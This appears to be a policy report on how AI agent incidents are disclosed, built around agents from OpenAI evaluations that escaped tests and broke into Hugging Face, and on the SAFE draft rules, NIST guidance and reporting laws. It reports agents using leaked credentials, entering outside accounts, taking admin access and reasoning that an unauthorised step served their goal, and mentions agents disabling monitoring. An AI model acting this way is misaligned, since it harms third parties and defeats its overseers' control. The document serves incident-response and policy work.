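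The new version repairs all eight, so the gap matters mainly to customers who want to search old logs for signs that somebody exploited the same flaw earlier.

### Late July: the commands and the other victims

Hugging Face published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on the same day as JFrog's notice. The timeline reconstructed about 17,600 actions and gave examples of the commands. Defenders could see the order and pace of the attack and compare each stage with what their own monitoring would have caught. But a note on the companion replay says that live credentials, hostnames and indicators are "redacted or genericized".

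Some of this redaction did little harm, because the agents had relied on ordinary public services that other companies could hardly block, and OpenAI had stopped the tests. The redaction did more harm to any organisation that wanted to know whether the agents had reached its systems too.

In its 28 July update, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. A few more accounts were involved in other evaluations. OpenAI did not name the services but said it would notify their owners directly. A company that had not heard from OpenAI could only infer that it was probably not among them.

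The technical report of 26 August names Modal, a cloud computing company, because the agents had taken over a customer's application hosted there. It introduces another company only as "Organization 1" and doesn't explain there why that company isn't named. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to that company beyond the use of one user's account, so probably few people needed a warning. Tailscale, which makes software for private networks, published its own account of how an agent had used a stolen Tailscale key at Hugging Face and which settings could have reduced the risk.

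### The reports of 26 August

When the full technical report appeared, it was more useful for showing missed warnings than for immediate defence. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and responders traced it to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

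OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, that in late May an internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission, and that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Its responders must now pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Other AI developers could adopt that rule immediately.

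OpenAI also commissioned an outside assessment of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried it out with a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, so it excludes the signs in May and the alert of 19 July. CrowdStrike separately helped OpenAI check its account of what the agents did in the affected networks.

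Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report, unlike METR's, quotes almost none of the models' reasoning verbatim. OpenAI's shorter summary does quote some. One agent noted that using a leaked token against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but that it still had a goal to reach. Other agents declined to take part. A victim has no way to obtain such records, which help show whether an agent misunderstood or disregarded its limits.

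The table shows when the main facts became public.

| Fact | Date | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent had carried out the attack | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| The models were OpenAI's | 21 July | OpenAI |
| The repaired version of Artifactory | 27 July | JFrog |
| The sequence of the agents' actions | 27 July | Hugging Face |
| The agents had entered accounts on four other services | 28 July | OpenAI, without naming the services |
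| The missed alert of 27 June, in OpenAI's own account | 26 August | OpenAI |
| IP addresses of the systems used in the attack | Withheld | Hugging Face redacted its indicators, and OpenAI's list of key events has none |

On a later page collecting its findings, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI wrote that it had first seen the incident primarily as a security issue but had since attributed it to misaligned behaviour. Whether an incident is labelled a security issue or misalignment affects who reads the notice and what the law may require, though Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model.

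### Detections written from the narrative

Security firms had no indicators, so they relied on public accounts of the intrusion. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, matched each stage described in those accounts to detection rules its customers could switch on. Most of these rules already existed, because the agents had used conventional methods once inside.

Elastic recommended watching for outcomes that an intruder can hardly avoid, such as a data-processing program opening a command shell, or a process collecting passwords and then contacting an unfamiliar address. It gave less weight to domain names because the agents kept moving their control channels between public services. It also passed on signs that Hugging Face's responders had used to recognise an agent. The agents repeated steps that had already succeeded, followed skilled moves with malformed commands, and left benchmark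 task names in their searches. Elastic advised using these signs only as context, since none is reliable enough to justify blocking anything.

Elastic had to guess at some details. Neither company had published a full list of the programs that processed the datasets, so Elastic offered its own examples of what to monitor. It also used invented data to replay the intrusion in its product, and it did not claim to cover everything the agents had tried. Its mapping to ATT&CK and ATLAS duplicated work that Secure Blink had already done with less evidence. If Hugging Face had listed the technique numbers itself, both firms could have started from what the victim knew.

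Elastic's summary listed OpenAI's evaluation models under "adversary". Under "victim" it listed Hugging Face and, in a note, OpenAI, whose own systems the agents had attacked. A format with one field for the attacker and another for the victim would not show that OpenAI was the source of the incident, one of its targets and the publisher of several notices about it.

### What a common format would have changed

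A shared incident identifier would have made the documents easier to connect. Hugging Face had one, IR-2026-07, which appears on its replay, but OpenAI did not use it in its July statement or its August summary. If every publisher had cited the same number, an administrator who found a new Artifactory flaw in her scanning tool could have used that number to connect the flaw to the intrusion. OpenAI and JFrog would still have had to confirm which flaws the agents exploited.

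Shared fields would also have made corrections easier to follow. Hugging Face could have entered "unknown" for the model on 16 July. A linked update on 21 July could then have replaced that entry and changed the event type from an attack to a control incident. OpenAI dated its additions and put them at the top of its statement, but people who had read the original had to revisit the page to see them. One reader commented on Hugging Face's disclosure to ask whether there was a feed for future security notices.

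A common format could have made the companies mark what they were withholding, and perhaps say why, but it could not have made them publish it. It also would not have produced a notice in May or June, when OpenAI's staff had not yet recognised the events as something to report. An industry alliance has since responded to the incident with draft reporting rules, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE).

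Hugging Face could not report a model it had not identified, so no format alone would have helped OpenAI learn sooner that its models were the source. A single indicator, the name of an OpenAI server that Hugging Face found in its evidence, might have been enough. OpenAI has not said when Hugging Face first found that name. If Hugging Face already had it on 17 July, when OpenAI called as a worried customer, it could have shared it under a restricted TLP label. OpenAI might then have stopped the tests before 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

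## The Shared AI Findings Exchange: an industry alliance's draft rules

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI named its own models as the source of the Hugging Face intrusion. The alliance develops open security tools for AI systems and agents. On 4 August it published draft rules for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Members would report incidents involving AI agents to the exchange, which would look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them.

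Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat led the drafting, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The foundation, which hosts open-source projects, published the draft as a public request for comments. Unlike the standard that Mittelsteadt and colleagues proposed in May, SAFE also covers agents that cause harm nobody intended.

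### Which events a member must report

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists three kinds of reportable event:

- an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation;
- an AI system breaches confidential information;
- an AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses.

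The duty to report does not depend on intent. The draft applies this to tests, saying that a company's belief that the target was fake "may explain an incident, but it does not remove the duty to report it". Anthropic had just had such a case. On 31 July it disclosed that three of its models had attacked targets during evaluations that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that one attack reached a real cybersecurity company's infrastructure. Under SAFE, a company only has to establish whose system the model entered, whereas under a rule based on intent it could spend weeks deciding whether such an event counted.

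This also avoids the dispute over whether to class a hijacked agent's actions as misbehavior or as a cyberattack. If a hidden instruction makes an email agent send out confidential messages, the member reports it either way.

Some serious events would still be hard to classify. When Anthropic's model submitted visa applications to the State Department, it used a form that was open to the public, so a lawyer could argue that it had not accessed anything without authorisation. An agent that uses a colleague's password and damages its own company's database has not affected a third party. An accounts agent that pays a fake invoice loses money but may not reveal any secrets. The near-miss rule might cover some of these cases, but a category for serious unauthorised actions of any kind would be clearer.

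The third trigger has a different weakness, because it depends on what the operator suspects. A company that watches its agents closely will suspect more, and so have more to report, than one that rarely checks its logs. The first two triggers reduce this problem because they apply once an agent has gained access or exposed something.

### What evidence it must keep

After an incident, members would have to preserve the prompts, the agent's traces (step-by-step records of what it did), its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. A vendor newsletter, TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026), counts nine categories of evidence in the draft, including records of when a person approved an action.

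Each of these records covers a different part of an incident. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the prompts show what somebody asked it to do, the permissions show why it was able to delete them, and the approval record shows whether an employee approved the deletion beforehand. Permissions may be the easiest to lose, because a sensible administrator changes them right after an incident.

Justin Boitano, a vice president at NVIDIA, compared the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder because it can record everything the agent does. Large companies can evidently keep such records. Uber contributed a system to the alliance that reconstructs what caused an agent's actions, and runs it on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. But the comparison only works if the company reporting the incident also runs the harness, because when a criminal runs an agent on his own computer, he has the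 records.

TinyFish argues that the evidence list effectively determines which incidents exist, because institutions will not see an event that leaves none of the listed records. The argument goes too far for break-ins, because the victim has its own logs, as Hugging Face did. It is stronger for near misses, where there is no victim and the operator's records may be the only sign that anything happened.

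The draft is more specific about duties and deadlines than about data fields. It lists evidence to keep but doesn't specify how to record it, so software might be unable to compare two members' records. SAFE could build on an existing format, such as CSAF's profile for security incidents or a STIX extension, instead of inventing one.

### The deadlines

Cybersecurity Dive and Axios between them give five steps.

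| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report |
| 90 days | Gives an update on repairs |

The order is sensible because people who may need to cancel a password immediately are notified first, and the exchange gets its report before the company has finished investigating. The public report is the least certain step, because its 30-day deadline is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". Some exception is necessary, since a report could otherwise reveal a flaw before its maker has fixed it. But almost any serious incident involves legal constraints, so a cautious company could postpone publication for a long time without breaking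 the rule.

When the reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. For OpenAI, four business days would have ended on 2 July if counted from the 27 June alert, and on 24 July if counted from the day its investigators linked the agents to Hugging Face.

A hospital whose systems the agent never touched would get no direct notice and might first read about the incident a month later. The exchange would be most useful to that hospital's security officer if it sent out urgent findings as soon as its analysts recognised them, without waiting for the member's public report.

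### From reports to shared guidance

SAFE's reviewers would examine the model as well as the other items on the Linux Foundation's list, which include safeguards, tools, the environment in which the agent runs, monitoring, human operations and dependencies on outside suppliers. A report that blamed only the model for the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, would have missed the flaw in JFrog's software and the decision to continue the tests after a warning.

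Where appropriate, SAFE could then publish reusable tests, detection rules, machine-readable policies, recommended settings and incident-response advice. Members have already contributed software that could help. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* mentions Microsoft's RAMPART, which testers can use to turn the findings from an incident into a repeatable check. For example, if an agent escaped through a badly configured package server, other companies could test for the same weakness without learning whose agent it was.

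This may be the most valuable part of the proposal for organisations outside the alliance. A small company is unlikely to read a long incident report, but it could run a test. The guidance would usually come after an alert, though, so it would do more to prevent future incidents than to stop one already spreading.

### The aviation system behind the idea

The alliance modelled SAFE on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the system to the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The crew misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and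 narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The alliance sees the same gap in AI. The Linux Foundation writes that companies usually investigate incidents internally and don't share what they learn. In late May, about six weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's staff saw an agent reach the internet without permission. Sharing a report of that event might have led other developers to check their own test environments, even if OpenAI had failed to act on it.

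ASRS works because people have good reasons to use it. According to the *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, the FAA asked NASA to collect the reports independently because pilots might not have trusted a regulator that could also punish them. NASA removes anything that could identify the reporter or others involved. It also tears off the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamps it with the time and sends it back as a receipt, normally without keeping a copy.

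The receipt matters because of what the reporter can do with it. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out a waiver for people who break an aviation rule and report it. The FAA may still find that they broke the rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their certificate if four conditions hold:

- they did not break the rule deliberately;
- the event did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence;
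- the FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years;
- they can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known of it.

The FAA also cannot use the reports in enforcement, except for information about crimes and accidents. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million. It has used them to issue more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could correct a hazard, about one for every 280 reports.

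### Where the comparison fails

SAFE has no equivalent of the waiver. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". The records a member keeps so that others can learn from them could therefore help somebody sue that member. The objection is strongest for near misses. After a serious break-in, a company that expects a lawsuit usually has to keep its records anyway, and the victim already knows that something happened. After a near miss, perhaps nobody outside the company knows, so reporting it creates a legal risk that the company could have avoided by staying silent.

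Copying the aviation rules would not solve this. The waiver covers penalties from the FAA, so a similar one for AI would leave a member open to claims from the people its agent harmed. The waiver also excludes accidents, and NASA passes reports of those, with names included, to the FAA and to accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Most of the events SAFE wants reported, such as an agent breaking into a stranger's system, are closer to accidents than to near misses, so protection like aviation's would probably apply only to the milder events.

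Boitano's flight recorder belongs to accident investigation too. The FAA explains that nobody investigates most ASRS reports or checks their accuracy, and that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data. SAFE is trying to combine two systems that aviation keeps apart: one for collecting many unverified accounts from people who trust it, and one for examining hard evidence after something has gone badly wrong. This could produce better findings than ASRS does, but it requires much more from the company that reports.

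SAFE would also find it harder than ASRS to keep reports anonymous. One pilot's mistake is hard to pick out among 10,000 reports a month. SAFE would receive far fewer, and an account of a model that escaped a test to steal the answers would identify OpenAI even without its name. Removing more details would help protect anonymity but make the reports less useful. ASRS removed the make and model of aircraft from its database until 1995. For AI agents, the model and its version are among the facts defenders most want, but they also identify the developer.

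ASRS, the aviation system, is good at revealing hazards, but the FAA warns against using its reports to estimate how common a problem is, because many events go unreported. SAFE would have the same limit, so its reports could show that agents keep escaping through the same kind of flaw, but not how often they escape.

### Will companies take part?

The alliance is relying on security teams' existing habit of sharing threat information. Julien Soriano, NVIDIA's deputy chief information security officer, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But he said this within days of the draft's publication, and the draft didn't yet require anyone to do anything.

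Organisations can also share information about an attacker more easily than information about their own mistakes. Even CISA's indicator-sharing service, which deals with attackers, struggled despite its legal protections. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their July incidents without any safe harbour. This shows that large companies sometimes disclose embarrassing events, particularly when others are likely to find out, but it is weak evidence that they would report a near miss.

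Neither company belonged to the alliance in August, nor did Google. This is a serious gap, because the rules would not have applied to the two developers whose models had just escaped. Hugging Face could have reported the intrusion it suffered, but only with the evidence available to a victim. The alliance does include some model developers. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety and Security* lists SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI among the partners.

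The alliance's support for open models may make it harder to recruit the missing companies. Red Hat, one of the drafters, contrasted the proprietary models that caused the Hugging Face intrusion with the open ones that helped resolve it. The draft says SAFE's rules should apply equally to open and proprietary models, and that no vendor or part of the industry should control its findings. A company that sells proprietary models might still hesitate to send its most sensitive records to a group that campaigns for open ones.

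The draft also invites government agencies to take part as "non-controlling observers". They could pass on warnings and learn about problems, but having them there may worry members, since the draft leaves regulators free to act. The FAA sits on ASRS's advisory committee but has agreed not to seek information that would identify anyone in a report. SAFE could adopt a similar rule for its observers without waiting for a new law.

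SAFE also has little penalty for failing to report. The Linux Foundation describes SAFE's purpose as shared learning, without a focus on blame or enforcement. That is reasonable for a voluntary body, since harsh penalties would leave it with few members, but it means the deadlines depend on each member's willingness to meet them.

### Status since August

The alliance grew from about two dozen organisations at launch to more than 120 when it published the draft. The Linux Foundation announced on 2 September that it had taken over the alliance's governance from NVIDIA, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). The move partly answers the objection that a single chip company was running the project. But SAFE still lacks an independent custodian like NASA, because the alliance's members include companies whose incidents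 the exchange would review.

At that time, the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still presented SAFE as its current request for comments and included no revised text or summary of the responses. The alliance does not appear to have adopted the rules by early December. Companies could already follow the draft's deadlines for warning victims and customers, which don't require an exchange, but the confidential reports need someone to receive them.

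## Government guidance and legal reporting duties

SAFE does not yet have an exchange to receive its confidential reports, but governments already collect reports of this kind. US federal agencies have mostly relied on voluntary guidance for AI developers, while California and the European Union require some reports. Most of these required reports go to an authority and stay there, so other defenders may learn nothing from them.

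NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, meant to help everyone learn and prevent harm. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority of an event that meets its criteria. Security alerts are a form of information sharing, but most of the new AI laws cover only incident reporting.

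### Ten voluntary practices

The most detailed federal guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said that summer that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred.

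| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and install technical controls; 2. Make the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Gather evidence, keep it and study it; 6. Limit the damage and stop the agent |
| Recover | 7. Check that the barriers hold, and improve them, before any agent restarts |
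| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly |

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They say the practices may also suit companies that deploy these agents, such as a bank that lets one work through its accounts overnight.

Their definition of a control incident requires that an agent's uninstructed actions compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to define the task or keep humans in charge. The policies may be "explicit or implicit", which is important because nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone. Anthropic's visa applications would probably qualify even if nobody had told the model not to use the real State Department form.

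A control incident need not affect outsiders or involve hacking. If an agent switches off its own monitoring inside a sealed test environment, that is a control incident, even though no outsider needs a warning. The agencies' examples include making payments, contacting outsiders and moving physical machinery without authorisation. An alert format designed only for break-ins would lack suitable fields for these incidents.

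A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. For example, if someone accidentally connected an agent's test environment to the internet, and the agent had hacking tools but never tried to leave, this was a near miss. In May, OpenAI's staff saw an agent reach the internet without permission. That agent had already crossed a boundary, so the event was probably a control incident, even if it harmed nobody. The difference could decide whether a company reports an event, because a reporting scheme may require reports of incidents but make reports of near misses optional.

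NSA (2026), one of the agencies that wrote the guidance, described control incidents differently in a press release, saying they involve "significant actions with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". By that description, the agent that switched off its monitoring in a sealed environment might not count, since it had no impact outside that environment. An email agent hijacked by a hidden instruction would count, because its user never intended it to send the messages, but the guidance expressly excludes such cases. A developer should follow the guidance, but a journalist or a small company may read only the press release.

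The agencies also want each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses. They list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now two companies may rate the same incident differently.

### Telling victims, government and the public

Under the last three practices, a developer should notify the parties its agent affected, then the government, then the public. These recipients need different facts. A company whose systems an agent entered needs to know which accounts to lock immediately, while the public version can leave out the company's name.

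NIST, NSA and CISA also ask developers to prepare a channel through which outsiders can report a control incident or send information about one. Such a channel could have saved time in July. Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, and a published address would have given it an obvious place to send that name.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. This criticism has some merit because most of the ten practices concern what a developer should do with its own agents. A victim may first need to find out whether the intruder is a criminal or an agent that someone was testing, and then obtain the developer's logs to learn what the agent took, but a voluntary practice gives the victim no right to those logs. In the agencies' defence, a victim can follow ordinary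 advice on responding to a break-in, and only the developer can prevent its agents from escaping.

A developer also cannot report an incident it has not noticed. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading AI companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone. It also recommends independent outside auditors, who might find incidents the company missed. Johnson reports that critics want AI companies to use established incident-response firms for this, instead of a small group of non-profits and private research organisations such as METR and Redwood Research.

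### NIST's unfinished work on incidents

The October guidance is one of several NIST projects on agents. In January 2026, NIST's AI centre published a request for information about agent security, covering threats, defences, ways to measure security, and ways to restrict and monitor agents in use. In February, the centre launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

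The work on identity could help with a format for alerts, though neither project set out to create one. If an agent carried a verifiable label naming its operator, a victim could find out within minutes who ran it. Criminals would remove or forge the label, but an AI company running a test would have no reason to.

More than 400 people attended NIST's workshop on incident management on 14 May. In its AI Action Plan, the government had told NIST to get AI included in the standards, frameworks and equipment that incident-response teams use. Raunak and Cihon proposed starting with two workstreams, one to update existing cybersecurity practices for attacks on AI systems and another to produce recommendations for misuse and malfunction, particularly where these threaten national security or public safety.

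This division makes sense for people writing guidance but is awkward for alerts. The accounts agent that pays a fake invoice belongs in the first workstream, and the agent that uses a colleague's password belongs in the second. In both cases, a security officer may see an agent misusing access it legitimately had, and she may have to send a warning before she knows whether anyone tricked it. A shared alert format would have to cover both kinds of incident and let the author change the category later.

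NIST published its report on the workshop, IR 8621, in November. NIST's announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists incident information sharing among the activities still to come. NIST also plans to update SP 800-61 (its main guide to incident response), explore new resources for model developers, and clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. That clarification could settle who should write an alert when a customer's agent causes harm using another company's model.

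### CISA's playbook for AI incidents

In January 2025, CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which the agency works with companies and foreign governments, published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. CISA developed it after two exercises in 2024 that involved about 150 AI specialists from government and industry. The playbook encourages companies to report AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities voluntarily, and explains what CISA does with the information.

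The playbook's main limitation is its definition of an incident. Raunak and Cihon quote it as an occurrence that jeopardises, "without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems the AI enables or creates, or of information stored on any of them. They use it for cases where the AI is under attack. The definition fits the theft of a model well, but it fits badly when an agent leaves its test environment and breaks into somebody else's website, because the AI is the source of the harm. A company could still tell CISA about such a case, but the playbook gives the company little guidance.

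The AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banks, hospitals and other industries already have such centres, which their members use to exchange warnings. Under the plan, the AI centre would cover threats to AI security across critical infrastructure. It would need a wider remit to be useful for control incidents as well.

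### What the laws require

Several laws now go further and require companies to report, but they cover different events.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Certain deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in the 24-hour case | Anonymous totals each year, from 2027 |
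| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report from that office |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay", which the code turns into 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing automatically |
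| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents affecting a product's security | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a final report | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The maker must tell affected users |
| US law on critical infrastructure (CIRCIA), not yet in force | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for payments | CISA | Anonymous findings each quarter |

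### Why the Hugging Face intrusion fell below California's threshold

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train the largest AI models. It requires them to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or bodily injury;
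- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

California officials said that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The statute's wording seems to explain why. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion.

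Only the fourth form leaves much room for argument. The agents did get past OpenAI's controls, but the incident would qualify only if they did so by deceiving OpenAI, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. A prosecutor might try to show this from the agents' recorded reasoning, but an official who saw a break-in with limited damage could reasonably conclude that the law didn't apply.

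The threshold spares companies from reporting every odd test result and the state from reading those reports. But the state may not learn of a dangerous failure until someone has been hurt. If the same agents had entered a hospital's network and a patient had died, OpenAI would have had to report it, even though the mistake in its test environment would have been the same.

Other defenders would learn little even from a compulsory report. SB 53 requires the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but not the model version, the tool calls or the flaw that the agent exploited. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though officials may pass them to the federal government or other agencies. Members of the public can use the same reporting mechanism, so a victim can report an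 incident without waiting for the developer to do so.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline would help New York respond, but the law would not have required a report on the Hugging Face incident if New York also limits reporting to incidents involving injury or catastrophic harm.

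### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's threshold is lower. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

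A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. It gives them two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and fifteen for most other serious harm, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI's investigators linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July, however long the agents had been active before then. After the first report, developers send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

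Reports under the code should also contain more detail than those in California, including the chain of events, the model involved, the harm and who suffered it, an analysis of the root cause, and related patterns from earlier monitoring, such as data on near misses. An author could turn such a report into a good public alert by removing confidential details, but neither the Act nor the code requires this.

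GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the intrusion, but it is less clear that the law required it to. The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and one of the models involved had not been released. EU rules also don't require an independent investigation or ensure that the lessons reach other developers.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

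The Cyber Resilience Act, which was written for ordinary products, is the EU law that comes closest to requiring a public alert. Since 11 September 2026, it has required makers of software and connected devices to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

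The maker must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the flaw and anything they can do to protect themselves. Where appropriate, the notice must be in a structured, machine-readable format. The Act doesn't name one, but CSAF would be an obvious choice. Unlike the AI laws, this duty gives useful information directly to people who can act on it.

An agent sold as software falls under the Act in principle, so its maker might have to report a prompt-injection flaw that criminals were using to steal customers' email. A service that runs only on the maker's servers is generally not covered unless it forms part of a product such as an app. Many agents are sold as services, and the rules for installed software fit them poorly, as EchoLeak showed.

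Control incidents raise a further difficulty because the Act defines exploitation as the work of a "malicious actor". The reporting duty had not yet taken effect when OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in JFrog's Artifactory. If the same thing happened today, JFrog could argue that no malicious actor was involved because the agents had escaped from a test. Its customers would still want to know, since a criminal could then exploit the same flaw. The European Commission could settle this by stating in guidance that the duty also covers flaws exploited by an agent that was not instructed to do so.

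### A US rule still waiting

In 2022, the US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which will require companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report substantial incidents to CISA, whether or not an agent was involved. The requirement depends on a rule that CISA expected to finish by September, according to SC Media's July report, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). By 10 November, the rule was still waiting for White House review, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

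CISA has added fields for ATT&CK details to its existing incident reporting form. If enough victims fill them in, its analysts could compare attackers' methods without extracting them from prose. But ATT&CK numbers reveal little about the use of AI, as MITRE's entry for LAMEHUG showed. To find out how many reported attacks involved agents, CISA would also have to ask victims whether they saw signs of one, and allow "unknown" as an answer.

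### GovAI's case for wider reporting

GovAI, a research organisation, argues that existing laws miss incidents from which other developers could learn. It cites the recent cases, which the public heard about from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies that agents had breached, even though several jurisdictions already required some incidents to be reported.

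Its September 2026 policy brief has seven recommendations. The first two would extend coverage to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. The Hugging Face intrusion is an obvious argument for the second, since it began in an internal test. Near misses may provide lessons with the least harm, but they are harder to cover because a legal duty to report them needs a clear boundary, and "reasonably foreseeable risk" could describe many ordinary mistakes. A regulator could start with a short list of specific events, such as an agent with hacking tools gaining unplanned access to the internet.

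GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Investigations depend on those rules because an investigator who arrives a month later can only examine what the company kept. GovAI also proposes more reliable agent attribution, which means working out whose agent did something. This could have spared Hugging Face a week of uncertainty in July.

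Another recommendation would require developers to plan repairs, have someone check that they made them, and ensure that lessons reach the rest of the industry. This comes closest to requiring public alerts, but it would leave open how soon developers must share lessons and in what form. A summary published six months later would be too late to help a company already facing the same attack.

### The worry about liability

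The remaining recommendation is to test "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports. Without that protection, a company's lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible, because a court could later treat a sentence like "we ignored the alarm" as an admission. Engineers are most likely to write such sentences in the first days after an incident.

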